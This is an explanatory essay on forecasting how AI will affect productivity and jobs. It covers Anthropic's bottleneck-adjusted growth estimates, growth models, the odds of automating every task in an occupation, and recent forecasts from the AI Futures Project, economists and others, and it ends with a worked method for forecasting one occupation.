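The same report estimates that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over ten years. Anthropic took a million conversations from November 2025, had Claude judge how long each task would take with and without AI, and weighted each task by its share of wages.

To allow for bottlenecks, Anthropic then applied a constant-elasticity formula to the tasks within each occupation. Growth economists use the same formula for whole economies. Its inputs here are the speedups on each task, weighted by the task's share of the worker's time.

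For example, a teacher might spend half her time preparing lessons and half in the classroom. Suppose AI makes preparation four times as fast and doesn't affect classroom time. The effect on her output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks. Her output rises by 117% when σ is 1.5, by 100% when σ is 1, and by 60% when σ is 0.5. The gain shrinks toward zero as σ does.

Anthropic's results for the whole economy follow the same pattern. The table gives the added growth in percentage points a year, based on conversations in the Claude app and on requests from software that businesses have connected to Claude:

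| Assumption | Claude app | Business software |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| σ = 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| σ = 1, allowing for failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| σ = 0.5, allowing for failures | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Bottlenecks cut the estimated gain in productivity growth by half or more. An extra 1.8 percentage points of growth a year would make productivity about 20% higher after a decade, compared with about 7% for an extra 0.7 points. The reduction is larger for business software because its use is concentrated on fewer tasks, so more of the surrounding work stays slow.

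The lower estimates may be closer to ordinary working life than a σ of 0.5 suggests. If each lesson takes the teacher 30 minutes to prepare and 30 minutes to teach, and AI cuts preparation to 7.5 minutes, she can teach 60% more lessons in the same time. The formula gives the same gain for a σ of 0.5. To double her output, she would have to replace some classroom time with extra preparation. The formula holds her time on each task fixed, so its result for a σ of 0.5 is the same as for a job whose tasks can't replace each other at all but whose worker can move freed time between them.

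The main estimate depends even more on which tasks are counted than on σ. Anthropic included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations. Lowering that minimum to 15 raises the estimate from 1.8 points to about 5. The conversations also predate Claude Opus 4.5, so the results describe models that are now a year old. The results are most useful for showing how much bottlenecks could matter, and are much less reliable as a forecast of growth.

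### Growth models

Growth models usually allow for complements, but their forecasts still differ widely. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) review estimates ranging from an extra 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year to growth that keeps accelerating. They trace the differences to how much human work each economist thinks AI can replace.

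*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's strict definition of a bottleneck. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task also does, or when the value of an extra unit of it rises without limit. If computing power is finite, people can keep doing such a task because automating it costs too much, but if computing power grows forever, they keep doing it only if automating it would be infinitely expensive. No experiment could establish an infinite cost, so a forecaster who assumes one has largely assumed that people will keep doing the task.

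Even a good growth model is a poor guide to a single occupation. Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, for example, spread automation smoothly over many tasks. That is reasonable for a national economy, where sudden changes in different firms average out, but a hospital or law firm needs to know which task will be automated last and when AI will be able to do it.

### Tracking bottlenecks and dating the last task

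Mollick's advice to watch bottlenecks addresses this problem directly, because it is the only one of the four methods that starts from the tasks that limit a job. Its main weakness is that people tend to watch one bottleneck at a time, usually the most visible one. If a job has several bottlenecks, AI can't do the whole job until it can do all of them.

Suppose AI still can't do ten of the tasks a job requires, and each has an 80% chance of being automated by the end of 2030. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all ten are automated by then is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If instead either all ten are automated or none are, the chance is 80%. Independent tasks would each need about a 98% chance for the whole job to reach 80%.

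With invented probabilities for the other years, the forecasts look like this:

| By the end of | One task | All ten, independent | All ten, moving together | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 25% |
| 2030 | 80% | 11% | 80% | 45% |
| 2032 | 90% | 35% | 90% | 62% |
| 2035 | 97% | 74% | 97% | 85% |

Full automation of the job by 2028 is very unlikely if the tasks are independent, and its taking until after 2035 is very unlikely if they move together. A forecaster who considers both cases equally likely should give a 25% chance to full automation by 2028 and a 15% chance to its taking until after 2035. Not knowing how the tasks are related therefore widens the forecast in both directions, which a single expected year doesn't show.

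Real tasks are probably somewhere in between. Several may depend on one ability, such as memory, so a new model could make them all possible at once. Others depend on something unrelated, such as a regulator's permission. If nine of a job's ten tasks need one ability and the tenth needs a regulator's permission, and AI has an independent 80% chance of gaining each, the chance that it can do the whole job is 64%.

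The forecast also changes if a person can take over the tasks that AI can't do. If the tasks are independent, there is a 38% chance that AI can do at least nine of the ten by the end of 2030, and a 68% chance that it can do at least eight. Large productivity gains are therefore likely to come well before AI can do the whole job, if the remaining human work is quick and easy to fit in.

### Current forecasts

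In a dramatic forecast published by the AI Futures Project in November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

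Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Their main evidence is METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

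They then extended several trends. Projecting "research taste", the skill of choosing promising experiments, in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Projecting the speedups that researchers report for themselves gives mid-2028. The group's full model, in which better AI also speeds up AI research, gives a median of February 2027 when fitted to the 1.7 figure.

Research taste is the bottleneck in this forecast, and the evidence that it is improving fast enough is weak. METR's 1.9 comes from an index made up mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable answers, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Under other assumptions, METR calculated values from 1.1 to 2.9. Models choose poorly between research proposals, which suggests that taste could lag behind the index. But AI that runs experiments very cheaply may not need to choose them as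 well as a person does.

The group's record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's scenario, AI 2027. They later raised that figure to about 75%. In November the group estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Other forecasters have also moved their dates, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Many of them were responding to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

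Lee doubts that AI will disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028 as massively as it has disrupted programming. His forecast depends on a different bottleneck, dealing with people and the wider world, which developers can't simulate well enough for training. The forecast would be doubtful if AI became good at selling or managing without such simulations, for example by learning from recordings of people at work.

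Lee and the AI Futures Project could both be right about the dates, because they are predicting different events. AI might become able to do all white-collar work in December 2027, but most employers would still need time to reorganise. Narayanan (2026) goes further in *What will be left for us to work on?*, arguing that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects jobs to change radically.

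In the largest recent survey of economists, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked separately about AI's abilities and its economic effects. They questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The typical economist expected annual growth of about 2.5%, somewhat above official projections. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Their median forecast for growth in 2050 under that scenario was only 3.5%.

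The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises economists' reasons why growth might be limited, including work that still needs people, slow adoption, ageing populations, and shortages of energy and chips. The need for human workers would matter less in the rapid scenario, where robots can do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people, but slow adoption and energy shortages could still hold growth back. The economists were far from certain, with an 80% range for growth of 1% to 7%.

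| Forecast | Prediction | Assumption about bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% chance of AI able to do all white-collar work before 2028 | Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace |
| Lee, November 2026 | No mass disruption of other professions in 2027–28 | Developers can't simulate work with people |
| Economists, survey ending February 2026 | Growth of 2.5%, or 3.5% with rapid AI progress | Adoption, energy and human work limit the gains |

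Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI would improve. The economic effect depends in large part on bottlenecks. But the economists also disagree with the AI Futures Project about AI's abilities. The economists' 14% for the survey's rapid scenario isn't directly comparable with the project's 35–65%, because that scenario includes robots, but the gap is still wide. The survey closed before most of 2026's AI progress, so the economists might give a higher figure today.

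### A forecast for one occupation

A forecaster can combine the useful parts of these methods. Take data analysts at retail companies, whose work includes a monthly sales report:

1. **Choose something to measure.** For example, predict whether most of a company's monthly sales reports will go out without any work by an analyst by the end of 2028. A prediction that AI will "transform" the job can't fail.
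2. **List every task the result needs, with the hours each takes.** Include approvals and waiting for information. Anthropic's coverage figures are a reasonable starting point, but the analyst herself will know about tasks missing from any database.
3. **Look for ways round each task.** Cross off anything the company could drop, buy or leave to a person at little cost.
4. **Test AI on the rest, using the company's own past reports.** Count a report as a success only if the company could have sent it, and repeat the test with each new model. The rate of improvement matters more than the first score.
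5. **Estimate the chances in sequence.** Suppose AI has a 60% chance of learning how the company's database treats returned goods. If it does, it has a 90% chance of also being able to check the report. If it can do both, there is a 50% chance that managers will accept reports nobody has checked. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 27%, although the average of the three numbers is 67%.
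6. **Work out the effect on jobs separately.** If the report takes a quarter of each analyst's time, a company with four analysts could manage with three. If cheaper reports lead managers to ask for more of them, it may keep all four.

Estimating each chance on the assumption that the earlier tasks have succeeded avoids having to treat the tasks as independent.

The forecaster should also write down in advance what would count against the forecast. If reports start going out without an analyst while AI still can't interpret the database, either that task was not the bottleneck or the company found a way around it, perhaps by recording returned goods separately.

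Kaufman (2026), in *Teleoperated Humans*, expects AI to change physical work by telling people what to do, much as navigation software directs drivers. An inexperienced worker with good instructions might then do a skilled repair. Forecasters who assume that physical work won't change until robots have better hands would overlook this way around the bottleneck.

If AI masters the database and the checks but analysts are still doing the reports a year later, the forecaster's list of tasks probably left something out. If one new model improves several tasks the forecaster had treated as unrelated, the remaining tasks may also improve together, and the forecaster should raise the estimated chance of an early finish. If three new models in a row bring no progress on the same task, the forecaster should push the forecast date later, even if the models' average scores are rising.

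The outcome at a single company can't show whether 27% was a good estimate. If the forecaster gave the same chance to forty workflows, you would expect about eleven to be automated by the deadline. But if all forty depend on the same ability, one new model could automate nearly all of them, or none might be ready in time, even if 27% was a sensible estimate. A fairer test would include workflows held back by different things, such as memory, physical skill and permission.
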